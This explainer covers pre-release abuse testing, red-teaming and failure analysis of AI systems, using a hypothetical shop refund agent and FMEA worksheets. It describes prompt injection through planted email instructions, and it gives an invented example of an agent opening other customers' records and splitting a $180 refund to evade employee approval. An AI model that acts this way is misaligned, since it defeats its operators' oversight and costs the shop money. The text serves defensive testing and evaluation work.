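# Abuse testing and failure analysis in AI evaluation before release

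## What are abuse testing and failure analysis?

Abuse testing is testing what a person who intends harm can get an AI system to do. Failure analysis is the structured study of how and why a system has failed or could fail, and with what effect. AI developers do both before they release a system, to find and fix faults and to decide whether to release it.

An abuse tester plays the part of a fraudster, a stalker or a would-be hacker and tries to get something harmful out of the system. A failure analyst lists the specific ways the system could go wrong, which engineers call failure modes, or traces a past failure to its cause. These failures can happen without anyone misusing the system. The two jobs often overlap, because a successful abuse attempt is also a failure that has to be explained.

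METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that testing a model before release is not enough, since a capable model can be dangerous while it is still inside the company. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares pre-release testing with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, products that mainly endanger the people who buy them.

### A practice with several names

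"Abuse testing" is not a standardised term. Developers and government agencies also use "misuse testing", "adversarial testing" and "safeguard testing", and they differ on what these terms cover. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency, covers deliberate misuse but not accidents. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* covers both malicious input and input that inadvertently causes harm, such as an innocent-looking question about health or religion that draws out a bad answer. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, part of its developer documentation, includes "adversarial, abusive, or unexpected inputs" under red-teaming, a term for open-ended adversarial search whose exact meaning is disputed. In software requirements, van Deursen and Cannegieter use "abuse case" for an outsider's attack and "misuse case" for something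 a legitimate user does.

These differences affect which cases a tester counts. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a parent's honest question about a medicine. A tester using Google's definition would record a failure, while one using NIST's scope would exclude the case as an accident. Anyone comparing two published failure rates therefore has to check first what inputs were used to produce them.

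### Four sources of harm

A hypothetical online shop uses an AI agent, an AI system that can use software tools as well as write text, to handle its customer service. The shop rents a language model from a developer and connects it to tools for looking up orders, reading and answering customers' emails, and refunding orders to the card used for payment. Under the shop's rules, the agent may refund up to $100 for an order that arrived damaged or never arrived. An employee must approve larger refunds. The agent may open only the records of the customer it is serving.

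Harm can come from users who intend it. For example, a customer who has received her parcel may claim that she hasn't, and persist until the agent pays her. With a general-purpose chatbot, this category includes users who want help with a scam or a weapon. They may try a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help its developer trained it to refuse.

Abuse can also start with a third party who plants instructions for the agent, which is called prompt injection. The agent reads emails, and anybody can send one. An outsider can write part of an email as an instruction to the agent, and if the agent obeys, someone with no account at the shop has influenced where the shop's money goes. The customer whose order is affected may know nothing about it.

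Other failures are plain errors that hurt an honest user. The agent might mix up two orders and refund the cheaper one, or tell a customer that her time limit has passed when it hasn't. These errors also include over-refusal, the refusal of a legitimate request, such as when the agent denies a refund to a customer who has a photograph of her smashed teapot.

Finally, the agent can exceed its authority without anyone asking it to. For example, it might open a second customer's records to settle a complaint faster, or split a $180 refund into two of $90 to avoid needing an employee's approval. The customer may see this as excellent service.

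Abuse testing covers dishonest customers and planted instructions. Failure analysis covers these too, along with honest errors and overreach. In practice, findings from one are useful in the other. For example, if an analyst notices that the agent sometimes splits refunds unprompted, an abuse tester will want to know how easily a thief could get it to do so on request.

Stamos (2026), in *AI Safety Part I*, a Stanford lecture, divides the field differently, sorting AI safety problems by the source of the harm: a human using AI as a tool, the system by accident, the system pursuing goals its designers did not intend, or the spread of AI through society as a whole. He treats prompt injection separately, as a security problem. Abuse testing and failure analysis don't cover the societal category, because testing one shop's refund agent would not reveal harms such as mass job losses, the example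 he gives.

### The model, the system and the layers around it

A model is the trained core, a very large set of numbers that turns input text into output text. A system is the model plus everything people have built on it, including written instructions, tools, data, safeguards, and the employees who step in. The shop's model cannot pay anyone without the rest of the system.

This is why a good test result for a model does not show that a product built on it is safe. The developer may have shown that the model refuses requests for help with fraud, but never tested it with this shop's refund tool attached. NIST suggests testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and inside the downstream system. It acknowledges that even these tests don't capture the whole risk, which also depends on what attackers want, what resources they have, and what defences society already has.

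Testing a model with its safeguards off shows what it can do, and testing it with them on shows whether they hold. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues criticize most AI companies for reporting only one of these results. When they looked at both for OpenAI's GPT-4o, they found that it had high dangerous capabilities and complied with harmful requests at a high rate. The capability result alone would not have shown whether refusals kept those capabilities out of reach, and the compliance result alone would not have shown how much harm the compliance could do.

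A safeguard is anything that makes harmful use harder, and developers use several in layers. During training, they filter dangerous material out of the data and teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers, which are programs that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable, can block a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user, and people review the doubtful cases. Developers also limit who may use the model and which features they get, and can close accounts. NIST also includes releasing the model in stages and working with outsiders, for instance to screen orders for synthetic genetic material.

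The shop can add layers of its own, and where it puts them matters. If it writes the $100 ceiling only into the agent's instructions, the ceiling holds as long as the model follows instructions. If it writes the ceiling into the payment software, the software rejects a larger refund no matter what text has reached the model. (A ceiling on each payment would still let through two payments of $90. The shop needs a ceiling on each order.)

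A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, gives up most of this control. In Stamos's comparison, a closed model has server-side filters, monitoring and rate limits around it, and the developer can patch a newly discovered jailbreak for all users at once. An open-weight model has only its safety training, which users can remove, and the developer can't patch copies that have already been downloaded.

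Developers combine several safeguards because any single one can fall short. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gives an example. OpenAI expected people to use GPT-3, its language model at the time, to write long misleading articles, so it capped the length of the text the model could produce. A pilot study then found that the caps made little difference to policy violations, and OpenAI came to think that short posts boosting misleading content might be the greater risk. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious code, but the misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies.

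Safeguards can also block legitimate use. Stamos reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both relaxed overly broad restrictions on chemical, biological and nuclear topics after finding this problem.

### Where the two methods come from

Abuse testing has a precursor in security engineering. Software designers had long written use cases, short descriptions of a complete interaction between a user and a system, such as checking a balance at a cash machine. McDermott and Fox (1999) adapted the idea in *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*, defining an abuse case as a complete interaction whose results harm the system, a person or program interacting with it, or another stakeholder.

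They required an abuse case to include actual harm. An interaction that reveals a secret key to the wrong person is not yet an abuse case in their sense, because nobody has done anything with the key. It becomes one if the key is then posted on a public website. For the refund agent, this requirement usefully separates a customer who gets $90 she isn't owed from one who only coaxes the agent into reciting its refund rules, which does the shop little damage. The requirement is harder to apply to systems whose text or images are themselves the harm, because a sexual image of a real person who never consented is harmful as soon as it exists.

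McDermott and Fox also described the abuser's resources, skills and objectives. Their example includes a "Script Kiddie", who wants to show off by breaking into many systems, and a "Nazgul", whose aims include industrial espionage, terrorism and war. AI developers now write a similar description, called a threat model, which states who might cause which harm, by what route and with what resources. NIST calls it a "threat profile".

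Sindre and Opdahl (2000) followed with the misuse case in *Eliciting Security Requirements by Misuse Cases*. *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases* defines it as a function that the system should not allow, and works through the example of an online shop with a customer, an operator and a crook. The crook floods the shop through its ordinary registration form. Sindre and Opdahl concluded that attackers can achieve many threats largely through a system's normal functions, so designers should settle what the system is for before they ask how someone might misuse it. This closely fits the refund agent, since the dishonest customer uses the refund tool's normal function without breaking into anything.

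Failure analysis comes from hardware. The US military published a procedure for analysing failure modes in 1949, and the version that became standard is the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). Contractors went through a design item by item and asked how each could fail, what that would do to the rest of the system, and how severe the result would be. They recorded the answers on worksheets, which AI teams have since adapted. (A widely used handbook, the Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), credits the method to NASA, but NASA did not exist in 1949.)

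The handbook's most useful distinction for AI is between a failure mode, which is what an observer sees, and a failure mechanism, which is what causes it. In its example, a transistor stops conducting between two terminals (the mode) because the chip inside has cracked (the mechanism). For the refund agent, "paid a refund on an order that had arrived" is a mode. The mechanism could be a persuasive lie, a planted instruction, a stale delivery record or an ambiguous sentence in the shop's policy, and each would need a different fix.

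Failure analysis methods from hardware engineering only partly carry over to AI. The Department of Defense stated that its standard did not apply to software. Hardware engineers could also look up how often parts fail in each way. For one common type of transistor, the handbook attributes 57% of failures to excessive leakage, 34% to low breakdown voltage and 9% to an open circuit. A team with a new language model has no comparably established figures. NIST instead suggests studying similar models already in use, which helps to the extent that they are similar.

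The traditions began to merge well before modern AI. Scenario Plus' *Misuse Cases* describes how Karen Allenby and Tim Kelly used a technique related to the misuse case to work out safety requirements for aircraft engines, where the threat is a malfunction rather than an attacker.

### What goes into an evaluation plan

Before testing begins, the people responsible write an evaluation plan covering what they will test, how they will test it, and which results would change the decision to release. Its parts come in this order because each depends on the ones above it.

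1. The question, narrow enough to have an answer. "Is the agent safe?" is hopeless. "Can a customer with no technical skill obtain a refund that the shop does not owe?" will do.

2. The system version. For the shop this means the exact model, the written instructions, the tools and their limits, and which safeguards are on. If any of these changes, the old results describe a different system.

3. The harms, each with a threat model. NIST asks about marginal risk, the risk that the AI adds to what was there before. Dishonest customers cheated human staff too, so the shop should estimate what it already loses to them.

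4. The tests: how many attempts, who writes them, and how much time, access and expertise the testers get. Google suggests starting with a few dozen handwritten examples in each category and then expanding the set with software.

5. The graders, the people or models that decide whether a response counts as a failure. Payment records settle most of the refund questions. Judging text is harder. Google warns that automatic classifiers can be inaccurate on loosely defined categories such as hate speech, and that human raters disagree with one another according to background and belief.

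6. The thresholds, fixed in advance. The shop might accept no unapproved refund above $100 in any attempt, and at most 4 undeserved smaller refunds in 200. A team that picks its numbers after seeing the results can always find some that the system passes. The Department of Defense wanted contractors to record their ground rules, including what would count as a failure, before the analysis started, and to document any later additions separately.

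7. The analysis. Here the team settles how it will count repeated or ambiguous attempts, how it will state its uncertainty, and which failures it will trace back to a cause.

8. The decision. The plan names the person who makes it and the choices open to that person, such as releasing the agent, releasing it without the refund tool, or delaying. NIST wants developers to write down concrete steps for the case where safeguards turn out to be inadequate, and to assess the residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

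Teams are tempted to leave the decision for later. The military engineers had the same problem. In the foreword to the 1980 standard, they conceded that the greatest criticism of their method was how little it had improved designs, and they blamed analyses that came too late and analysts who worked apart from the designers.

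## How do they relate to red-teaming and other tests?

An evaluation plan can include other methods besides abuse testing and failure analysis. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, often with its safeguards off. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that testers put to many models to compare their scores. Red-teaming is an open-ended adversarial search.

| Activity | Question | Who usually does it | Fixed or open cases | Product |
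|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | What is the model able to do? | Developers, government institutes, subject experts | Mostly fixed tasks | A score or a judgement of ability |
| Benchmark | How does this model compare with others on the same questions? | Anyone with access to the models | Fixed | Scores comparable across models |
| Red-teaming | What failures can an adversary find? | Staff, outside experts, crowdworkers, other AI models | Open, and testers adapt as they go | Examples of failures |
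| Abuse testing | Can a certain kind of abuser get a certain harm out of the system? | Developers, firms that deploy the system, experts on the abuse | Fixed scenarios, with scripted or improvised attempts | Examples of abuse, and a success rate if the attempts are scripted |
| Failure analysis | How could the system fail, or why did it fail, and with what effect? | Engineers and people who know how the system is used | Open at first, then a structured list | Failure modes with their causes, effects and possible fixes |

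For the online shop's refund agent, a capability evaluation might show that the underlying model can invent a convincing story about a lost parcel. A benchmark would show whether the model refuses to help with fraud more often than its rivals do. Red-teamers would get an account and a week to make the agent misbehave any way they could. An abuse tester would play one particular customer, who has no technical skill and wants a refund for a parcel that arrived. If the agent paid her, a failure analyst would work out why.

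People use the term "red-teaming" loosely, as they do "abuse testing". *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, describes three common kinds of red-teaming scenario, in which testers imitate innocent users, imitate people who mean harm, or try to get around the safety filters. The second kind is abuse testing. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) found that people often use "red-teaming" interchangeably with "capability elicitation", the practice of drawing out what a model can do. So when a developer writes in a system card (its published report on a model) that it "red-teamed" the model, readers still need to find out what the testers did.

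### Open searches and fixed tests

Suppose the shop's red-teamers make 400 attempts in a week and obtain 30 refunds that the shop does not owe. That is a success rate of 7.5%, but the figure depends heavily on how the testers spent their time. Perhaps one of them discovered that the agent grants refunds to customers who blame a thieving neighbour, and got 25 of the 30 refunds with that story. If she had stopped using it after two refunds and her remaining attempts had failed, the team would have reported 7 refunds in 400 attempts, or under 2%, even though the agent was just as easy to deceive.

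Red-teaming can show that a failure exists without showing how common it is, and an unsuccessful search does not show that there are no failures. CSET recommends treating the results as a snapshot of what can happen under particular conditions, not as an assurance of safety.

A fixed test does give a rate. If the shop writes 200 attempts in advance and runs them all on each version of the agent, a fall from 20 successes to 2 is a fall from 10% to 1%, and it can't be caused by testers losing interest. The shop's threshold of 4 undeserved refunds in 200 makes sense only for a test of this kind. However, the rate describes those 200 attempts, not the shop's actual customers. If none of the attempts hides instructions in an email attachment, the agent could pass every test and still obey instructions hidden that way.

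Benchmarks give every model the same prompts, so people can rank the models. Ofcom describes a proof-of-concept benchmark that the industry group MLCommons released in 2024, with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm and a program to grade the answers. But a fixed list is slow to update when fraudsters invent a new scam or a self-harm community changes its slang, whereas red-teamers can adapt the same day.

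Ofcom advises red-teamers to calculate an attack success rate, the share of their prompts that produce the harm, and to set a threshold for it. This is reasonable once the team has written the prompts down and can run them again, but by then the exercise has become a fixed test. It makes sense for testers to search freely first, then turn what they find into fixed cases, including regression tests that check whether an old failure has come back.

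### Is red-teaming "security theater"?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked whether red-teaming is "security theater", a measure that makes people feel safer without doing much to protect them. Politicians and AI companies were by then presenting red-teaming as a central part of AI safety, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned it eight times.

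Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined six red-teaming exercises that they found through public reports and news stories. In five of these, companies tested their own models: Microsoft tested Bing Chat, OpenAI tested GPT-4, DeepMind tested Gopher, and Anthropic tested two early versions of Claude. The sixth was a public event at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where attendees tried to break a variety of models. The researchers also surveyed 104 research papers on red-teaming and jailbreaks.

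The six exercises differed in method, focus, testers and duration. Some organisers ran a single round of tests, while others used early results to decide where to look next. One exercise focused on national security, but broad searches for "harmful" behaviour were more common. Some teams consisted of chosen experts, some of crowdworkers or conference attendees, and some of language models. Two exercises continued for six or seven months before release, whereas crowd testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Organisers published examples of the harmful behaviour in only three cases, and none published the full cost.

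The research papers differed just as widely on what would count as success. Feffer and colleagues sorted them by whether people would agree that the behaviour under test was harmful. In 69 of the 104 papers, the risk was one people disagree about, such as hate speech, which has many definitions. Another 19 covered only risks that the researchers thought everyone would recognise, such as a model leaking private information. Fourteen covered both kinds and 2 covered neither. The attacker's assumed access also varied, from only typing prompts to tampering with the model's training data or running a separate copy of the model.

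The researchers concluded that the field was spending too much effort on behaviour that may be acceptable in context. They cite work showing that attempts to suppress such behaviour lead to over-refusal, as when a model won't explain how to buy a can of Coke. They admit that their sorting is rough. For example, they count writing phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords, as unacceptable in any situation, yet companies send fake ones to their own staff as training.

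All six exercises found harmful behaviour, and none led to a decision against releasing the model. Feffer and colleagues think a company's own red team will probably never recommend blocking a release, because of its conflicting interests, and outside testers who might recommend it usually have no power to enforce it. It was often hard to tell whether the developers had fixed what the testers found.

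Feffer and colleagues say that red-teaming verges on security theater when people offer it as the answer to every worry about a model's safety. This criticism is narrower than their paper's subtitle, "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?", might suggest. They accept that companies may do more in private than they disclose. They also report that in all six cases red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which is a strong reason to keep doing it.

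None of the six exercises stopped a release, but this is weaker evidence than it first appears. A company that abandons a model after a bad test has little reason to publish a report about it, so a search of public reports would tend to miss such cases. Ofcom mentions one partial counterexample from outside the six, in which OpenAI limited the release of Voice Engine, a synthetic speech generator, after small-scale tests showed a high risk of misuse. The complaint about missing information is harder to answer, because outsiders can't distinguish a serious exercise from a token one if the developer doesn't disclose what its testers tried, what they found and what it fixed.

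Feffer and colleagues drew up a list of questions to help organisers improve red-teaming. A good evaluation plan would already answer many of them. Others are easier to forget, such as whether the testers' resources match those of a real adversary, what incentives the testers have, and who is responsible for fixing the problems found.

### Proposals for making it more rigorous

At a CSET workshop in December 2024, participants from universities, government and companies acknowledged that AI red-teaming still had no agreed best practices. According to CSET, part of the problem is that when a company says it will red-team a model for safety, people tend to take this as a promise that the model will be safe afterwards. But red-teaming only tries to measure safety and does not improve it.

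CSET suggests testing an unguarded version of the model alongside the guarded one whenever the aim is to judge the safeguards. This would address the complaint by Bowen and colleagues that most companies report only one of the two. CSET also proposes measuring how much testers have to rewrite a prompt that got past the old safeguards before it gets past the new ones. This would quantify the change, but it would be a poor measure of an attacker's effort if the attacker can have a language model do the rewriting.

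CSET also suggests that developers could closely restrict what a system may do, rather than list everything it must not do, and have red-teamers test that boundary. This suits the shop's refund agent well because it needs only a handful of permitted actions, so anything outside them is plainly a failure. The permitted actions of a general-purpose chatbot can't be listed so briefly.

CSET also criticises exercises that test a model apart from the system around it. For instance, such exercises can't fully show how much a model would help a hacker, because that depends partly on the target network.

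Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, take this criticism further. They trace red-teaming to the war games of the nineteenth-century Prussian army, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and to later American military units whose job was to challenge their own side's assumptions. In their view, AI companies have kept the practice of attacking but stopped questioning assumptions, because they mostly test models they have already built. They want companies to red-team both the model and the whole system, with the system-level work done at seven stages from the first idea to retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. The shop's red team, for instance, might ask whether an ordinary web form could handle refunds.

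They also want red-teaming to be part of a wider programme of test, evaluation, verification and validation, the engineering term for all the checks that a system meets its specification and serves its purpose. They follow CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which classes AI red-teaming the same way. Feffer and colleagues likewise regard it as one form of evaluation among several, and this view seems uncontroversial.

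The broader definition is more doubtful. A team that asks how a system could fail at each stage of its life is largely doing failure analysis, and calling this red-teaming makes an already vague word vaguer. Majumdar and colleagues have not tested the framework they propose, and they concede that practices from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI systems, which behave probabilistically.

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) are more confident that such practices will transfer. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* argues that AI red-teaming should become a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming, in which teams attack a whole computer system as a realistic adversary would. Sinha, Feffer and Heidari also worked on the security theater paper, so the proposal is partly their own answer to the problem they described there.

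They support this with a comparison of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming, drawn from an earlier review. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. But no AI paper reported the preparatory stages that are routine in cybersecurity, such as agreeing terms with the system's owner or scanning the system for weak points. This gap is wide, though published papers don't fully reflect what working teams do.

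According to Sinha and colleagues, AI testers could take four things from cybersecurity:

- Threat models that describe particular attackers. They note that critics have faulted jailbreak research for ignoring easier routes to the same material, such as a web search.
- Rules of engagement, which testers and the system's owner agree in advance. These set the scope of the test and protect testers who act in good faith.
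- Coordinated disclosure, in which testers report a weakness privately so that everyone affected can fix it before publication. Researchers once told OpenAI that they could extract training data from ChatGPT, and OpenAI patched the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness.
- Shared, well-maintained tools. Most open-source tools for AI red-teaming are research code that nobody regularly maintains.

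Cyber teams would also have to adapt. They are used to flaws that a programmer can fix with a few lines of code, but many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. The people running the system must therefore build other defences around the model.

Sinha and colleagues also set out the opposing view, that AI is fundamentally different from other software and needs its own disclosure centres and rules, and that borrowing a structure from cybersecurity during a period of rapid change would hold the field back. They reply that attackers don't care about the distinction and will go for the weakest part of a system, whether or not that part is AI. This is persuasive for the refund agent, since a thief who can't talk the agent into a refund may try to steal the password of the employee who approves large ones, but less so for failures with no attacker, such as a chatbot giving bad advice to a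 distressed teenager. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that cyber teams have traditionally worried about harm to organisations, and advise them to consult psychologists and other experts when the harm is to people.

### What an exercise involves

Ofcom divides red-teaming into four phases. The team first plans the exercise by recruiting members, setting objectives and inventing scenarios. It then writes attacks and runs them on the model, analyses which ones produced harmful output, and finally acts on the findings.

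Ofcom made up an example to show what red-teaming might cost. A large social media service, used mainly by children, wants to add a chatbot that produces text and images. It first tests whether the chatbot will generate content that promotes eating disorders. The testers invent several users, including a child who is only asking about exercise and food and a child who already has an eating disorder. They write prompts by hand, then use a language model to expand these into a set of 10,000. In the example, the chatbot does worse with images than with text, and the service adds filters before launch.

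Ofcom's estimate of resources is more useful. It assumes a team of 12: a specialist in AI, a specialist in the harm, and ten technologists needed mostly to run the attacks. Together they work 143 person-days: 43 on planning, 55 on running the attacks, 30 on analysing the results and 15 on the report. So well over half the work happens before or after the attacks. The estimate excludes computing costs, which Ofcom expects to be small for most services, and the cost of any fixes.

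Red-teaming exercises vary widely in size. Ofcom reports that OpenAI invited 50 experts to test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each, or 500 to 2,000 hours in total. Meta used 350 people to test Llama 2. Anthropic collected nearly 40,000 prompts from 324 crowdworkers over eight months. Ofcom thinks small firms can also run useful exercises, since one person can test for a handful of harms by hand.

Ofcom also found that some firms skip the last phase because they are eager to launch. It advises them to set aside time and money for fixes and to keep the option of cancelling the release.

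### Who should take part

Red-teamers can only report what they recognise as a failure, so it matters who they are. Outsiders are useful partly because they know things the developer's staff do not. Ofcom describes how ActiveFence, a safety company, tested language models in seven languages with prompts that native speakers had written or translated. The prompts for hate speech in Bengali used phrases that Bangladeshi nationalists direct at Hindus, which an English-speaking team would probably not think of. Snap hired hackers to attack its image features, and one of its safety staff was surprised that many of the hackers got past the filters despite knowing little about AI.

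*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, makes the more political argument that a company's employees should not be the only ones to decide what counts as acceptable behaviour from an AI system. The researchers interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events, including the one at DEF CON, which one of the two organisations behind the study had helped to host.

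Singh and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 produced pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers as people of several races. The usual explanation is that Google had been adding words about diversity to users' requests so that pictures of chief executives, for instance, would not all show white men. Some people held that a model should not repeat the biases of the past, and others that correcting them falsified history. A wider group of testers might well have caught the problem with the soldiers before release. But the public would still have had to argue about how the model should depict chief executives, and Singh and colleagues want that argument to happen openly.

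Companies have been wary of external red-teaming. In comments to NIST that Feffer and colleagues analysed, Google said it should be required or recommended only "where necessary and technologically feasible", but did not explain how to judge feasibility. To keep costs down, Intel wanted to start with technical experts and professional red-teamers and bring in others as needed. Mozilla called for independent testing, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wanted red teams to represent a system's expected users. Some developers forbid outsiders to red-team their models, according to Ofcom, and people who do it anyway risk losing their accounts or facing legal action.

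Bringing in the public does not guarantee a thorough search. Crowd testers with little time tend to look for harms that are easy to produce and may leave harder ones untested. None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied gave a crowd both open-ended instructions and generous resources, so those cases can't show how well a crowd would do with both.

Singh and colleagues also object that organisers invite the public only to test systems that already exist. Customers who try the refund agent a week before launch might discover that it turns down people who can't send a photograph of the damage. By then the shop has decided to require photographs as proof and built the agent around them.

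## How are failures anticipated before testing?

A team can list many of a system's likely failures before there is anything to test, when changes are easier to make. Researchers have proposed three of the methods engineers use for this for AI systems. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team takes each part or function of the system and asks how it could fail. In fault tree analysis, the team starts from one bad outcome and works backwards to its causes. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the team maps who or what controls each action and asks how that control could go wrong. Any of these methods might have led the online shop to ask, before it built its refund agent around photographs, what would happen to a customer who can't send one.

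### The FMEA worksheet

An FMEA team records its analysis in a worksheet with one row for each failure mode. The team starts with a function, something the system is supposed to do, and derives the failure modes from it. According to Quality Digest, a trade magazine for quality engineers, a function can be lost, get worse, come and go, work only in part, or do something nobody intended. If the function is "pay the refunds that the shop owes", an agent might pay nothing, pay days late, pay on some days and not others, pay half the amount, or pay people who are owed nothing.

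The team then adds a cause and an effect. In the car industry's current version, according to Quality Digest, the cause lies one level below the thing under study and the effect one level above it. In the shop's case, the model mistakes text in an email for an instruction (the cause), so the agent pays a refund (the failure mode), and the shop loses money (the effect). Separating the levels stops a team from listing "the shop loses money" as a failure mode, which would give the engineers no idea what to fix.

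Next, the team notes any existing check and gives the failure three scores from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how often the team expects the failure. Detection is how hard the failure is to catch before it does harm. The name is misleading, because a high detection score is bad. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* scores it this way, and multiplies the three scores to get the risk priority number:

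risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The result is between 1 and 1,000. Finally, the team writes down what it will do about the failure and who is responsible. The three rows below are for the refund agent, with invented scores, and are shown as columns to fit the page.

| Column | Invented refund policy | Planted instructions | Disclosed address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Explain the shop's refund rules | Pay the refunds that the shop owes | Answer customers' questions about their own orders |
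| Failure mode | States a rule that does not exist | Pays a refund because an email told it to | Gives one customer another customer's address |
| Cause | The written policy doesn't cover the question | The model mistakes text in an email for an order | The look-up tool will open any record |
| Effect | A customer relies on a false promise | The shop loses money, repeatedly if the trick spreads | A stranger learns where someone lives |
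| Existing check | Staff compare a daily sample of chats with the policy | An accountant reviews refund totals each month | A filter looks for addresses in replies |
| Severity | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Occurrence | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Detection | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Risk priority number | 72 | 168 | 72 |
| Action | Have the agent quote the policy word for word | Make the payment software demand proof of loss or damage | Limit the tool to the signed-in customer's records |
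| Owner | Customer service manager | Payments engineer | Database engineer |

Teams usually score failures using a reference table. Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria* gives a severity of 4 to 6 to failures that leave a customer somewhat dissatisfied, and 7 or 8 to those that leave one highly dissatisfied. This scale works for the invented policy, but it is a poor guide to the disclosed address, because putting a woman in danger from a violent ex-husband is much worse than dissatisfying a customer. A team analysing an AI system will usually have to write its own scale.

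Teams can easily neglect the action and the owner once they have scored the failures. VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023), a white paper on the handbook shared by the German and American car industries, tells teams to set deadlines as well, and to confirm that each action worked. They can then score the failure again. If the shop replaced the monthly review with an alert that flagged suspicious refunds within the hour, the detection score for planted instructions might fall from 7 to 3, and the risk priority number from 168 to 72.

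FMECA, an older name in which the C stands for criticality, is an FMEA that also ranks failures by how serious and how likely they are. Most FMEA worksheets now include scores, so the two names overlap. For instance, *Risk Management in Magnetic Resonance* uses the name FMECA for an analysis that multiplies the same three scores to get a "Priority Risk Index". It follows the scoring with a root cause analysis of the most critical effects, a redesign of the process, and a test of the redesign.

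### The tie at 72

The invented policy and the disclosed address both score 72, so a shop that fixed problems in order of score would have no reason to fix the address problem first, even though a disclosed address could get a customer killed and an invented policy is an annoyance.

This happens because the formula multiplies ranks. An occurrence score of 6 means "more often than 2", but not how much more often. Suppose the shop's scale defines 6 as one chat in 100 and 2 as one in 100,000. The invented policy is then a thousand times as common as the disclosed address, but it counts as only three times as common in the formula. An article in Quality Digest calls this "bad math" because people assign the ranks subjectively, so the distance between two ranks has no fixed size and multiplying them is invalid.

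Changing the severity scores can change the ranking, even if the order of severity stays the same. If the shop raises the severity of the disclosed address from 9 to 10, the address is still the most severe of the three failures, but its number rises to 80 and it now ranks above the invented policy. If the shop instead scores planted instructions at 7 and the address at 8, the order of severity is still the same, but the address's number is 64, the lowest of the three.

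The numbers are also unevenly spread. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different numbers, and the highest are 1,000, 900, 810, 800 and 729. Twenty-four combinations give 72. One of them, with a severity of 1, an occurrence of 8 and a detection score of 9, describes a failure that happens very often but bothers almost no one. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) concludes that the method is easy to apply but seriously flawed.

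Car manufacturers had a workaround for this problem. Quality Digest (2020) describes two factory defects that both score 240. Inspectors catch nearly all cases of the first, but a missed case can kill the customer. They catch very few cases of the second, which is only a minor annoyance. The old rules required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its overall score, so the deadly defect could not be overlooked. The same rule would require the shop to deal with the disclosed address.

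The industry's shared handbook has since replaced the risk priority number with an "action priority" of high, medium or low, which teams look up in a table that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. For a medium priority, the team should either improve its checks or record why they are good enough. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), an engineering standard for FMEA, also introduced action priorities.

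The table avoids the multiplication, but it does not rank failures by severity alone. A failure with a severity of 9 can still be rated low priority if it is rare and the existing checks are good, and the shop may well see its address problem that way. If the shop wants that failure at the top, it should sort by severity first and use occurrence and detection to break ties. This is manageable with three rows, or thirty, but on a long worksheet the team could spend months on severe but far-fetched failures while the agent misinforms customers every day.

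### Fault trees: when two checks fail together

*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) as a bottom-up method, in which analysts start from component failures and predict their impact. Analysts building a fault tree work from the top down. An FMEA team considers one failure at a time and tends to assume that everything else is working. This can make a system with two checks look safer than it is, because both checks can fail at once.

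Suppose the outcome to avoid is the shop refunding more than $100 for an order that arrived. The analysts write this outcome at the top of the diagram. It occurs only if the agent recommends the refund and an employee approves it, so the analysts join these two events with an AND gate. Under each event, they list alternative causes joined by an OR gate. The agent may have acted on a lie, followed a planted instruction, or read a delivery record that wrongly lists the parcel as lost. The employee may have approved the refund without checking, or checked the same incorrect record.

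The analysts then search for the smallest sets of causes that are enough to produce the outcome, which engineers call minimal cut sets. A lie or a planted instruction produces it only if the employee is also careless. The wrong delivery record is enough by itself because it misleads both the agent and the employee, so neither of the two checks that the shop believed were independent catches the error.

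Suppose, for illustration, that among requests for large refunds on orders that arrived, the agent falls for a lie or a planted instruction in 3%, the employee approves without looking in 5%, and the delivery record is wrong in 0.5%. Because the agent and the employee rely on the same record, an error in it defeats both checks. The combined failure rate is therefore 0.5% plus 3% of 5%, or about 0.65%. An analyst who overlooked the shared record would add up the causes on each side and multiply the totals, 3.5% by 5.5%, to get about 0.19%, less than a third of the correct figure. Even the correct figure assumes that the other causes are unrelated, but a convincing lie might fool both the agent and the employee.

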